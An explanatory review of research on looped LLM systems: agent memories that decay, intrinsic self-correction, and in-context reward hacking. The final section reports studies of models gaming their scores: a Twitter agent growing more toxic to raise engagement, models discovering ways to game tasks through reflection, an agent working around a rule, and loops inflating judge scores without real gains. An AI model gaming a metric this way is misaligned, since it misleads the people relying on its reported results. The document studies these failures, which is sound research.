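Performance on new tasks similarly rose and then fell. Zhang and colleagues built memories with Agent Workflow Memory and tested them on 50 held-out tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The agent's success rate was 20% without memory, 64% with a memory built from 8 examples, and 20% with one built from 128, so the additional examples had cancelled the benefit. In one consolidated memory, they traced some of the harm to a procedure that kept the agent clicking "Next" through pages of results when it should have clicked "Buy Now". Deleting that procedure raised the success rate.

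Stronger models and more freedom didn't prevent the decline. Zhang and colleagues gave four recent models full control of their own memory files through OpenCode, a general-purpose coding agent, and tested them on 50 puzzles along the way:

| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
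| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

According to the caption to these figures, every model fell to or below its no-memory level by step 400. That is wrong for Claude Sonnet 5, which finished eight points above that level. Its memory had lost more than half of its benefit but still helped it solve four extra puzzles. GPT-5.5 gained at most one puzzle and ended five below where it started.

A fall from the best score is weak evidence on its own that the memory has got worse. The best score is the highest of several noisy measurements, so the final one will tend to be lower even if the memory is stable. The same problem affects the survey of seven published memory systems, in which every system fell from its peak in at least one test. But some of those drops are too large to be noise. ACE, despite its itemised edits, lost 50 points on AppWorld when GPT-5.4-mini ran it.

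### Which part of the update does the damage

Zhang and colleagues also varied what GPT-5.4 could see and do when it updated its memory. They fed it the same 400 solved puzzles one at a time, then tested it on 50 new puzzles of the same kinds. Without memory, it averaged 38.6%.

| What the model may do when it updates the memory | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Edit existing lessons (the usual method) | 43.2% |
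| Only add lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the solutions and write no lessons | 76.6% |

They conclude that editing lessons in place does the most damage, but these numbers don't clearly support that ranking. Forbidding edits gained 6.8 points, no more than the usual method varies between runs. Hiding the old lessons while the model wrote new ones gained another 20 points. Apparently a model that can see its earlier mistakes tends to write new lessons that agree with them. This effect depends on how often the model updates. When it received eight puzzles at a time, hiding the old lessons no longer helped, perhaps because they also show where new material belongs. Letting the model delete lessons helped at both batch sizes.

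Fewer, larger updates helped too. With the usual method, final accuracy was 43.2% when the model consolidated one puzzle at a time, 47.8% with eight and 59.0% with 32. With batches of 32, accuracy did not decline overall between steps 100 and 400. A bigger batch lets the model compare more examples before it writes a rule, and reduces the number of rewrites.

Stored solutions may have finished first partly because the test suits them. There are only 42 combinations of object choice and action, so after 400 examples the memory will usually contain a puzzle similar to the new one, with working code. Results from other tasks are more varied but still favour the records. On AppWorld and AlfWorld, Zhang and colleagues compared a full log of past attempts with four versions of lesson-based memory, using several models. The log scored higher in 25 of the 28 comparisons. All three exceptions were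 on AppWorld, including one with Claude Haiku 4.5 in which ACE scored 74% and the log scored 66%.

Zhang and colleagues describe the entries in these logs as summarised attempts, so the logs were not entirely raw. The model had shortened each entry separately but had never merged it with others or rewritten it later. The comparison is therefore evidence against merging and repeated rewriting, but not against shortening a record once.

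### How a deleted error can return

A bad lesson can return after it is deleted, because it may already have influenced the records the model draws lessons from. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this cycle error reproduction. Suppose a shopping agent has a stored rule to look at three pages of results before buying anything. It follows the rule and stores the attempts that succeed. A developer later deletes the rule. When the model next looks for lessons in its successful attempts, it finds that they all include three pages of results, and it writes the same rule again.

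To limit this, Wang and colleagues store only attempts and their outcomes. For each new task, the program retrieves up to five similar attempts and either puts them in the prompt or has the model write guidance from them. The guidance can be a set of useful actions, an overall strategy or a list of mistakes to avoid. A selection rule picks among these options based on what worked on similar tasks. The program discards the guidance after the attempt, so in terms of the 98% model, each lesson goes through only one rewrite.

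They compared this with three memories that keep stored attempts, stored lessons or both. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks and then attempted held-out tasks with its memory frozen. The success rates, averaged over three runs, were:

| Model and tasks | No memory | Attempts | Lessons | Both | Guidance on demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, AlfWorld | 29.3 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 33.3 | 54.7 |
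| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 33.3 | 45.3 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 46.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout, ScienceWorld | 9.4 | 20.0 | 18.9 | 7.2 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, AlfWorld | 70.4 | 84.4 | 84.7 | 81.9 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 36.0 | 50.7 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ScienceWorld | 27.2 | 43.8 | 34.0 | 36.3 | 52.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B, AlfWorld | 72.7 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, WebShop | 43.3 | 48.0 | 45.3 | 51.3 | 53.3 |
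| Gemma-4-31B, ScienceWorld | 44.2 | 51.7 | 46.7 | 56.3 | 54.1 |

Guidance on demand averaged 59.9%, stored attempts 53.5%, both together 49.3% and stored lessons 49.0%. Guidance on demand did worse than the memory that kept both on ScienceWorld with Gemma, and worse than the older Reflexion method, which scored 98.0%, on AlfWorld with Gemma. It led by only one point on WebShop with Llama. In this experiment, stored lessons beat the no-memory agent in all nine settings, by about eight points on average, but keeping the attempts usually helped more.

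The clearest evidence against storing lessons comes from a narrower comparison between two versions of an agent that wrote guidance for its current task. One version stored the guidance for later, and the other discarded it. Discarding worked better in all four settings that Wang and colleagues tested. On AlfWorld, the success rate with Llama was 54.7% with discarding and 26.7% with storing, while the gap with Qwen was only 3.3 percentage points.

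None of this shows how often error reproduction happens. Stored guidance can do harm just because the agent rereads it, and the on-demand memory still keeps attempts that earlier guidance influenced, so errors could still reproduce there. Wang and colleagues looked for the cycle directly by flagging any lesson that coincided with a success rate at least five points lower. In most of six settings, lessons written from attempts made under a flagged lesson were more likely to be flagged themselves, in one case by 55 percentage points. They call this an association. If a lesson mainly comes up in hard tasks, it and the lessons drawn from those tasks will look harmful even if they are all correct.

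Their analysis suggests having the program record which lessons were in the prompt during each attempt. A developer who deletes a bad lesson can then also exclude the attempts made with it. This prevents the model from learning the error again from those records, though it could still make the same mistake from scratch.

### When a true memory applies to the wrong task

An accurate memory can still cause harm if the model uses it where it isn't relevant. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that call software tools. In one example, the memory records that the user likes to skim novels quickly. When the user later asks the agent to merge a large product catalogue, it sets the validation mode to "quick" when it should be "comprehensive".

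The study used 105 scenarios from fields such as healthcare, finance and law. Each pairs a personal trait, such as impatience or thrift, with a professional task where that trait is irrelevant. It measured the share of important settings that changed for the worse compared with the same request without memory. Across eight models, the share was 38% to 83% with memories of the trait and 5% to 12% with neutral personal memories.

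These rates are a worst case, because a model refined each scenario over up to four attempts to produce the largest effect. They don't show how often ordinary users would have this problem. Some of the effect also came from shared vocabulary, such as a memory containing the word "quick" and a setting with that name. When Dabas and colleagues swapped memories between scenarios to remove this overlap, 85% of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for GPT-5.4.

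Summarising makes this harder to avoid. Dabas and colleagues passed the same preferences through three widely used memory systems and found that these often removed the personal context and stored the preference as a general instruction. "Skims novels" can become "prefers speed", much as the invoice memory lost the word "Dublin". But the agents also changed the settings when the prompt contained the full memories, including their personal context. Keeping the original wording therefore gives the model the information it needs to recognise an irrelevant memory, but it may still fail to do so. Dabas and colleagues tried warnings in the prompt and filters for relevance, and neither solved the problem completely.

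### Keeping the records without keeping everything

Most of this evidence favours keeping records of past attempts and treating lessons as notes that the program can replace. Zhang and colleagues let an agent keep both. Using only the lessons never beat having no memory, using only the records gave nearly all the gain, and using both added a few points. They recommend that an agent keep its records and consolidate only when there is a good reason. It is less certain that an agent can decide well by itself when to consolidate. In ten repeated runs, agents that made this choice scored higher than agents that had to consolidate at every step (49.0% to 43.2%) when puzzles came one at a time, but lower when puzzles came in batches of 8 or 32.

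The obvious objection to keeping records is that they pile up. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, 400 puzzles with solutions filled about 250,000 tokens, or roughly 630 tokens each. At that rate, about 1,600 puzzles would fill a million-token prompt, and attempts at longer tasks take up far more room. The researchers write that a growing pile of episodes can't be the long-term answer. Even the safest way of writing lessons, in which the model can't see its old ones, has this problem. The model couldn't avoid repeating earlier lessons, and with batches of eight it wrote nearly five times as many entries, which eventually no longer fit in the prompt.

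Retrieval partly solves this problem, because an archive can grow while the prompt stays the same size. Wang and colleagues put only about five past attempts into each prompt. On AlfWorld with GPT-5.4-mini, Zhang and colleagues measured 91% success with the full log, 89% with a sample of 64 attempts, 77% with a sample of 16, and 52% with no memory. A modest selection can therefore keep most of the benefit, at least when new tasks resemble old ones.

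Summarising is necessary when the answer depends on a pattern spread over hundreds of attempts, or on combining parts of several attempts that don't look alike. Good lessons can also help a lot. In a small test by Wang and colleagues on 30 AppWorld tasks, an agent solved 7 (23%) without any lessons, 12 (40%) with correct lessons written in advance and 6 (20%) with incorrect ones. The possible gain from correct lessons in that test was much larger than the loss from incorrect ones.

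Another option is to check lessons before they enter the memory, which is central to Lam and colleagues' design. The closest test so far had mixed results. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 screen each new lesson on WebShop, the success rate with lesson-based memory rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when they added the approved lessons to their on-demand memory, so that the lessons appeared in every prompt, the success rate fell from 56.0% to 44.0%.

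Another repair is to change the prompt and keep the memory as it is. Zhang and colleagues ran an automatic search for a better prompt to use with a memory that had already decayed, and accuracy rose from 47.9% to 66.3%. The best prompt instructed the model to treat any stored strategy as a tentative hint and to ignore it if it conflicted with the current examples.

The results suggest that a long-running agent should keep an archive of its attempts outside the prompt and occasionally rebuild its lessons from that archive in one large pass, without seeing the old lessons. The archive must be detailed enough for this, and it will eventually be too large for the model to read at once. The developer then has to sample it or summarise it in stages, and either method can also lose a rare exception such as the Dublin invoice.

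## Can a model correct itself without outside feedback?

In many loops, no ledger, test or person checks the model's work. The program prompts the model to review its own answer, then replaces that answer with the revised one. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction. A review can fix a wrong answer or spoil a right one, so its effect on accuracy depends on how often each happens and how many answers were right initially.

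### Repairs and spoiled answers

Suppose that a model answers a share `a` of questions correctly. At each review it fixes a share `g` of its wrong answers and spoils a share `b` of its right ones:

```
a' = a(1 - b) + (1 - a)g
```

Suppose a model reviews its answers and, on average, fixes 15% of the wrong ones (`g` = 0.15) and spoils 5% of the right ones (`b` = 0.05). If it starts with 60 right answers out of 100, it fixes 6 and spoils 3, so it ends with 63. A model with the same rates that starts with 85 fixes 2.25 and spoils 4.25, so it falls to 83. The second model's score drops because it has more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to fix.

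If the reviews continue, accuracy moves towards the point where repairs and losses cancel out:

```
limit = g / (g + b) = 0.15 / 0.20 = 75%
distance from limit after t reviews = (1 - g - b)^t * starting distance
```

Here each review closes a fifth of the remaining distance. After ten reviews, the first model is at about 73% and the second at about 76%.

In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived this formula and tested it over five rounds with eight models. They estimated both rates from a single review, and the predicted curves came close to the measured ones. When they raised or lowered the starting accuracy, the final accuracy still converged to the same value.

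The formula assumes that both rates stay constant. This is plausible in the experiments by Yang and colleagues, because the program showed the model only its latest answer. A loop that also keeps old drafts and criticisms may behave differently. The rates can also change because some errors are easier to fix than others. Suppose 10 of the 40 wrong answers are slips, which a review fixes 60% of the time, and the other 30 come from things the model doesn't know, which a review never fixes. The first review fixes 6 of the 40, or 15%. Ignoring any answers the first review spoiled, the second starts with 34 wrong answers, of which only 4 are slips, and fixes about 2.4, or 7% of the 34. In that case, a limit calculated from the first review is too high.

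If the program has a reliable test and keeps every answer that passes, the model cannot spoil a right answer, so `b` is zero and the limit is 100% for any `g` above zero. With `g` = 0.15, the model that started at 60% reaches 82% after five reviews and 92% after ten, even though it is no better at reviewing than before. Random guessing would also work. On a question with five options, guessing among the four untried ones fixes a quarter of the wrong answers at the first retry. With a less reliable test, wrong answers that pass are never corrected, and right answers that fail go back to the model, which may spoil them.

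### Self-Refine and the reply to it

In 2023, Madaan and colleagues reported that having a model criticise and revise its own work raised scores by about 20 points on average across seven tasks and three models. The largest gain was for GPT-4's dialogue replies, from 25.4% to 74.6%. On school maths problems, the gains were between 0 and 0.2 points. ChatGPT's feedback on its maths answers was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. When an outside source told the model which answers were wrong, the gain in maths rose to more than five points.

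The 20-point average is hard to interpret because it combines ordinary success rates with what appear to be shares of head-to-head preferences. Each model's two dialogue scores add up to 100, so if the revision had made no difference, the first drafts would have scored about 50%, not 25.4%. A better sign that the revisions themselves helped is that people preferred ChatGPT's refined outputs even when each had to beat all of four fresh drafts. Madaan and colleagues also examined 35 failures in code and maths. In 94% of them, the feedback misplaced the error or suggested a bad fix, and the model failed to carry out good advice in only 6%.

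Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, replied that several earlier gains on reasoning tasks, including those of Shinn and colleagues, depended on knowing the correct answers. The program compared each answer with the reference and stopped as soon as they matched, which sets `b` to zero. Huang and colleagues ran up to two reviews with this help and then without it. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge:

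| Model and test | First answer | Program stops at the correct answer | Two reviews without this help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

The contrast is largest in the second row, where GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% when the program protected its right answers and fell to 41.8% when it didn't. The prompt may have contributed to the fall, because an instruction to find problems with an answer implies that there are some. GPT-4-Turbo lost much less with more neutral prompts, and its smallest loss in maths was from 91.5% to 91.0%, or one question out of 200. These experiments give no sign that reviewing answers helped the models of 2023 to reason, but some of the losses are too small to show that it harmed them.

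Huang and colleagues also objected to comparing methods that call the model several times with a single call. In multi-agent debate, copies of a model read and criticise each other's answers. With nine responses, debate raised GPT-3.5's score on GSM8K from 76.7% to 83.0%, but taking the most common of nine independent answers gave 88.2%. It is useful to compare any method that uses extra calls with a simple vote over the same number of responses.

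Huang and colleagues' last objection concerned the first prompt. One task in Self-Refine was to write text that uses 20 to 30 given concepts, and refinement had raised ChatGPT's coverage of the concepts from 44% to 67%. The original prompt did not clearly ask the model to use all of them. When Huang and colleagues added that instruction, the first draft covered 81.8%, and refinement lowered coverage to 75.1%. The earlier gain therefore came at least partly from giving the model an instruction during refinement that the first prompt should have included.

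### When a test finds the error but not the cause

Even if a test keeps the model from changing right answers, the model still has to work out how to repair the wrong ones. Olausson, Inala and colleagues studied this with programming problems in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023). The model wrote several programs, and the system ran each one on a set of tests. If none passed, each failing program and its error message went back to the model, which explained the failure and wrote a new version.

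They compared this with spending the same number of attempts on fresh programs. With GPT-4 on a set of problems called APPS, ten initial programs with one repair each had 1.05 times the pass rate of 20 fresh programs. Two initial programs with ten repairs each had 0.97 times the pass rate of 22 fresh ones. Varied starting points therefore mattered more than repeatedly repairing a few programs. The best setting for GPT-4 beat fresh sampling by 8%.

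Poor explanations limited GPT-4's repairs. When 16 programmers wrote feedback on 40 of its failing programs, 52.6% of its repairs passed the tests, compared with 33.3% when it used its own feedback. On the hardest problems, the rates were 14.7% and 3.7%. Olausson and colleagues judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations clearly inaccurate, but only 7 of the 80 human ones. The programmers sometimes wrote that they were unsure, which GPT-4 never did. Current models write better code, so these rates are out of date. But the experiment separates the benefit of a pass or fail verdict, which keeps `b` low, from that of a good explanation, which raises `g`.

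### When checking is easier than answering

A model can only gain from checking its own work if its checks tell right answers from wrong ones. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured this directly. They had a model write 128 answers to each question and judge each answer, then kept those it rated well:

```
generation-verification gap = accuracy of the kept answers
                              - accuracy of all answers
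```

In a hypothetical example, a model gets 60 of 100 answers right, and its own check passes 90% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. That leaves 54 right and 24 wrong answers, so accuracy rises from 60% to 69%, a gap of 9 points. If the check passed 90% of both, accuracy would stay at 60% and the gap would be zero, even if the written reasoning looked thorough.

On maths problems, the smallest models had a zero or negative gap with nearly every checking method. When one model checked another's answers, the gap grew with the size of the checker and shrank with the size of the model that wrote the answers, because larger models make errors that are harder to detect. A single model that improves gets better at checking but also makes errors that are harder to detect, so it isn't clear whether stronger models will gain more or less from checking themselves. When the models scored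 their own answers from 1 to 10, all of them gave 10 most often. A checker may also reward an answer just for sounding convincing.

Song and colleagues also found that the models stopped improving after two or three rounds, but they retrained the models between rounds, so this figure doesn't apply to loops with frozen weights.

### Can a closed loop add information?

A common argument against these loops is that a model can't improve by reading its own output because no new information enters. This is correct for facts about the world. The output depends only on the weights, the prompt and some random choices, and the random choices reveal nothing about the fact in question. A standard result in information theory, the data-processing inequality, then sets a limit:

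```
I(fact; output) <= I(fact; weights and prompt)
```

Here `I` measures how much knowing one thing reveals about another. If neither the weights nor the prompt reveals how Bauer in Munich writes dates, reviewing the output repeatedly won't reveal it either. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 survey, makes the same point about self-criticism, noting that internal feedback can't supply knowledge the model lacks. A trivia test by Song and colleagues is consistent with this. Their largest Qwen-2 model answered 41.5% of the questions correctly, and filtering its answers by its own judgement changed that score by less than half a point.

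But the argument doesn't rule out every kind of improvement, because a model can fail to use information it already has. For example, the clues of a sudoku puzzle contain all the information needed to solve it, yet the same Qwen-2 model got only 8.8% of its 4-by-4 sudoku answers right. Keeping only the answers it judged correct raised this by 17 points, to about 26%. The gain came from further computation and required no new information. The smaller Qwen-2 models gained almost nothing, so easy checking helps only if the model can do it.

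The distinction is less clear for facts that the model has learned but doesn't recall at first, because a different question or a second try may bring them out. The near-zero trivia result shows that judging finished answers did not help, but some of the wrong answers may still have come from failed recall rather than missing knowledge.

Even very brief outside feedback can add information. A right-or-wrong verdict carries at most one bit, and identifying the right answer among five equally likely options takes about 2.3 bits. In Huang and colleagues' experiment on CommonSenseQA, the program ruled out one option each time it rejected an answer. A loop that uses such verdicts therefore receives outside information, even if the model writes every word of the feedback.

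### Self-correction in 2025 and 2026

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) is the largest recent comparison, and is separate from the memory experiments by Zhang and colleagues. It covers 29 models with public weights, including some reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Having a model review its own answer once lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and test. The table shows six examples that Zhang reports in detail. BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about a passage, and Corr2Cause asks which causal claims follow from given correlations.

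| Model and test | Before | Wrong answers fixed (`g`) | Right answers spoiled (`b`) | After | Implied limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 86% | 21% | 1.4% | 88% | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89% | 35% | 5.4% | 88% | 87% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17% | 35% | 19.1% | 43% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 80% | 48% | 4.2% | 86% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 67% | 40% | 3.3% | 78% | 92% |
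| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Corr2Cause | 64% | 26% | 3.4% | 71% | 89% |

The last column is a projection, because it applies the limit formula to a single measured review. Llama-3.1-70B fixed a larger share of its errors than Olmo did but still lost accuracy, because it started above its limit. The last three rows are reasoning models, which all gained accuracy and changed few right answers to wrong ones.

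The biggest gain in the table may be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B can solve most GSM8K problems when it writes out its working, so its first score of 17% suggests that the set-up held it back. If so, the review partly made up for a poor first attempt, as in the concept-writing task. Phi-4-reasoning-plus fell from 1,220 to 1,216 right answers out of 1,319 on GSM8K, but about half of its first attempts reached the length limit before the model had finished its working. We can therefore learn little from this result about reviews that follow a completed chain of reasoning.

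The wording of the review prompt also affected the balance between corrections and new errors. Zhang tried five prompts with 11 models on BoolQ, starting from the same first answers. All five lowered average accuracy, and a neutral prompt lowered it least. Prompts that pushed harder for a change produced more additional errors than additional corrections.

Zhang also trained a small classifier to decide from the first answer whether to ask for a review. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, reviewing every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while reviewing selectively raised it to 86.0%. But for Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, the classifier left accuracy at 56.1%, when reviewing every answer would have raised it to 83.7%. Zhang calls these results exploratory. The classifier also learned from correct answers, which are a form of outside feedback introduced before the loop starts.

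Models correct themselves better when they can check their answers against explicit conditions. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models on SAT problems, which ask for a set of true and false values that satisfies every condition in a list. Such a set can be hard to find but is simple to check. Depending on the model, self-correction fixed between half and all of the wrong answers and made at most 6% of the right ones wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's from 97% to 100%. On BBEH, a broader set of reasoning problems, accuracy also tended to improve more on the kinds of task that two judge models rated easier to verify.

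Some of the other gains look less like correction. On expert-level multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 11% to 13.5%. Stav and colleagues report that the review turned 8.5% of all answers from right to wrong, which means the model lost about 77% of its original right answers. It had probably guessed most of them, and the review replaced those guesses with new ones.

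The evidence is mixed on whether stronger models are worse at fixing their own errors. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a study by Li (2026), which found that weaker models correct a larger share of their errors because stronger models' errors are deeper. The figures from Stav and colleagues support this only in part. Gemini 3 Pro Preview fixed about 9% of its errors on open-ended BBEH questions, the lowest share of the five models, but 25% on multiple-choice questions, the second-highest share. It spoiled 0.5% of its right answers on the open-ended questions and 3.5% on the multiple-choice ones, far less than the other models in both cases.

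Reasoning models also correct some of their mistakes before they give a first answer. Stav and colleagues suggest this is one reason Gemini gained only 1.4 points on the open-answer questions and 1.1 on the multiple-choice ones. Developers can train this ability with problems whose answers a program can check. A model may therefore correct itself during the loop without outside feedback because it received plenty of it in training.

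The claim that models can never correct their own reasoning does not fit this evidence, especially for problems with checkable conditions. Stav and colleagues did not compare review with majority voting, so it is less clear that review is the best use of the extra model calls. Newer models now outperform Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the strongest model in their study, and may correct themselves at different rates.

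Self-correction is harder to measure when no answer is simply right or wrong. When Stav and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to reconsider its clues in the word game Codenames, it changed them in about 99% of turns, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The technical writer Tom Johnson (2025) reports a similar experience in *The allure of iterative improvement loops (AI experiments)*, though his account is an anecdote about one text, which he judged himself. He asked Gemini to improve a blog post ten times in a row and thought the second and third drafts were the best. From the seventh round on, Gemini mostly swapped words, and the final draft contained awkward sentences that he would never say. The loop on its own would have returned that draft, but Johnson discarded it and went back to his original.

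## How does a loop come to raise its score without getting better?

Johnson could discard Gemini's last draft because he read it himself. Most loops instead keep or discard outputs based on a score, which may come from a test, a count of clicks, or a judge (a model that rates outputs in place of a person). The score can keep rising while the work stays the same or gets worse. Researchers call this reward hacking or metric gaming. When the weights are frozen and the effect comes through the prompt, they call it in-context reward hacking.

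### Optimisation without training

A loop can raise its score without any change to the model's weights because its later prompts contain earlier outputs, their scores and often the judge's comments. Language models tend to continue the patterns in their prompts. If drafts with a confident closing paragraph scored 8 and drafts without one scored 6, the next draft will probably include one, whether or not it helps the reader.

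Many programs also keep a new output only if it scores higher than the old one, so the prompt fills up with high-scoring outputs. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute* (2025) warns that, in one such method, outputs that exploit a flaw in the score are the most likely to stay in the prompt, where they steer later outputs towards the same flaw.

It helps to write the score as a sum:

```
score = goal + judge's error
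```

Suppose a firm uses a loop to improve a payment reminder. The goal is how well the letter works for customers, and the judge happens to like confident openings. With invented numbers on a scale of 10:

| Draft | Change | Goal | Judge's error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 6.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | Adds the missing due date | 7.0 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| 3 | Adds a confident opening | 7.0 | 1.0 | 8.0 |
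| 4 | Makes the opening longer | 6.5 | 2.5 | 9.0 |

The program receives only the last column. From draft 2 to draft 4, the score rises by 2 points, but the letter gets half a point worse.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured both parts of this sum for models that refined their own translations. One Yoruba sentence is about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. GPT-4 translated it as four rats that had developed diabetes, and kept both mistakes through two refinements. It mainly changed "At this point" to "Currently" and then to "Presently". On a scale from -25 to 0, where 0 is a perfect translation, the scores were:

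| Version | Human score | GPT-4's score | Judge's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First translation | -11 | -11 | 0 |
| First refinement | -12 | -10 | 2 |
| Second refinement | -11 | 0 | 11 |

GPT-4's average overrating of its own work on 50 such sentences grew from 8.1 to 14.6 points over ten rounds, and Gemini's grew from 9.6 to 17.6. The one person who scored the translations found no measurable improvement. However, the program accepted a refinement only if the model scored it higher, so the model's own score could only go up. Refinement did sometimes improve the output. When GPT-3.5 had to write texts using about 30 given concepts, the share of texts that included them all rose from about 2% to about 20% by the fifth round, though the model's estimate of its progress rose much faster.

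Some of a judge's error is random. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had judges score each response ten times, and at least one rating in five differed from the judge's most common one. A loop that keeps the highest-scoring draft can turn this noise into apparent progress. Suppose that every draft deserves a 7 and the judge is equally likely to give it a 6 or an 8. If the program keeps the highest-scoring of four drafts, its score averages 7.875, because all four get a 6 only once in 16 times. The kept draft is no better than the others, and if the judge scored it again, the new score would average 7.

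Scoring an output again doesn't remove a consistent bias in the scorer, such as a bias toward confident openings. A loop that keeps selecting for that bias can over-optimise, which means raising an imperfect score so far that the outputs serve the actual goal less well. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which this is inevitable, even if the program only picks the highest-scoring of several outputs and never trains the model.

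### When the score leaves something out

*Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) is one of the first accounts of the problem. In its example, an agent that has to increase engagement on Twitter retrieves its earlier tweets into the prompt and makes them more controversial, which raises both engagement and toxicity. The score measures engagement accurately, but it leaves out civility, which the account's owner presumably also wanted. The experiment used simulated people, so it doesn't show how strong the effect would be on a real platform.

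The paper distinguishes two processes. In output refinement, the loop changes the text it produces, as with the tweets. In policy refinement, it changes how it does the task. For example, an agent that gets an error message might find a way around the rule that caused it.

Tests on a fixed set of prompts miss both. One might ask for a single tweet and check it for toxicity. The model has no earlier tweet to outdo and no engagement figures to react to, so it may well write something harmless. The toxicity builds up only when the results of one tweet influence the next, so a developer has to run the loop to see it.

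*Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar difference between single attempts and loops. The researchers showed models their reward after each attempt and asked them to reflect on how to do better. The models then found ways of gaming the task that were rare or absent in thousands of single attempts, and the stronger models found them more often. A high reward on these tasks required gaming, so the results show that reflection can uncover such strategies but not how often it would in ordinary work.

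### An author and a judge with the same weights

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Jane Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) reports the most careful comparison with human readers, an essay-editing experiment. (Alexander Pan led the engagement study.) The researchers started with 23 college application essays written by people. One copy of a model, the judge, scored each essay and suggested improvements, and another copy, the author, rewrote it. They ran five rounds with GPT-3.5 in both roles, then repeated the experiment with GPT-4 in both.

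The judge, the author and the 23 human annotators all worked from the same written rubric, which covered grammar, depth, detail and style. The annotators were native English speakers with a background in the humanities. Three of them scored each version, and none saw more than one version from the same editing run. An offline judge, the same model with the same instructions, scored each essay in isolation and had no influence on the editing.

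With GPT-3.5, the judge inside the loop gave higher and higher scores, while human scores fell at the end. The two clearly agreed only on grammar and punctuation, where both scores kept rising. On the other items, human scores stopped improving after one round or later fell back.

A sample GPT-3.5 transcript shows how the scores could rise. The judge first wrote that the essay lacked vivid sensory description and gave it 5 for detail. The author changed "The wind was howling so loudly" to "The wind howled loudly" and made similar substitutions throughout. The judge then praised the vivid sensory descriptions and raised the score for detail to 8. It also asked for deeper reflection, so the author added two sentences explaining the moral after the essay's closing joke, and the score for depth rose from 7 to 9. In the next round the author returned the same text unchanged, and the judge lowered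 the score for detail from 9 to 7.

Much of the inflation seems to have come from what the judge had read earlier in the conversation, such as its own suggestions and the author's attempts to follow them. Jane Pan and colleagues suggest instead that the author and the judge share the same blind spots, so the editing drives the essays towards text that both misjudge. If that were the main cause, the offline judge's scores should have been inflated too, because it has the same weights, but they stayed close to the human ones.

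They also varied how many earlier rounds each role could see. The judge's scores and the human scores diverged when both roles saw one earlier round, and more so when both saw three. When one role saw one round and the other saw three, the gap was no longer statistically significant. So giving the judge a long history was not enough by itself to inflate its scores, although with only 23 starting essays, the experiment could have missed a real but smaller gap. It isn't clear why matching histories should matter so much.

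GPT-4 did better. Its judge still gave higher scores than the human readers did, but the human scores also rose in the later rounds. Two models are too few to establish a trend, though Xu and colleagues also found less bias in larger models.

### Judges without the right answer

Essays leave room for disagreement about quality. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, used school maths problems instead, so every answer was simply right or wrong. The judge saw the problem and a proposed answer but not the correct one. Zhou kept the correct answers aside and used them only to measure how far the judge was off:

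```
gap = judge's pass rate - true accuracy
    = (1 - accuracy) * share of wrong answers accepted
      - accuracy * share of right answers rejected
```

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones. If 20 answers in 100 are right, it accepts 72 wrong answers and rejects 1 right answer, so it overstates accuracy by 71 percentage points. If 90 are right, it overstates accuracy by only 4.5 points. The same judge is far more misleading on tasks that the model usually gets wrong, which are the tasks where people most want improvement.

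Zhou's main experiment trained a small model to produce answers that its own judge accepted. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at about 20%. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing the model's written reasoning. When the model could write out its reasoning, its accuracy started at 84%, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy after training was under nine points.

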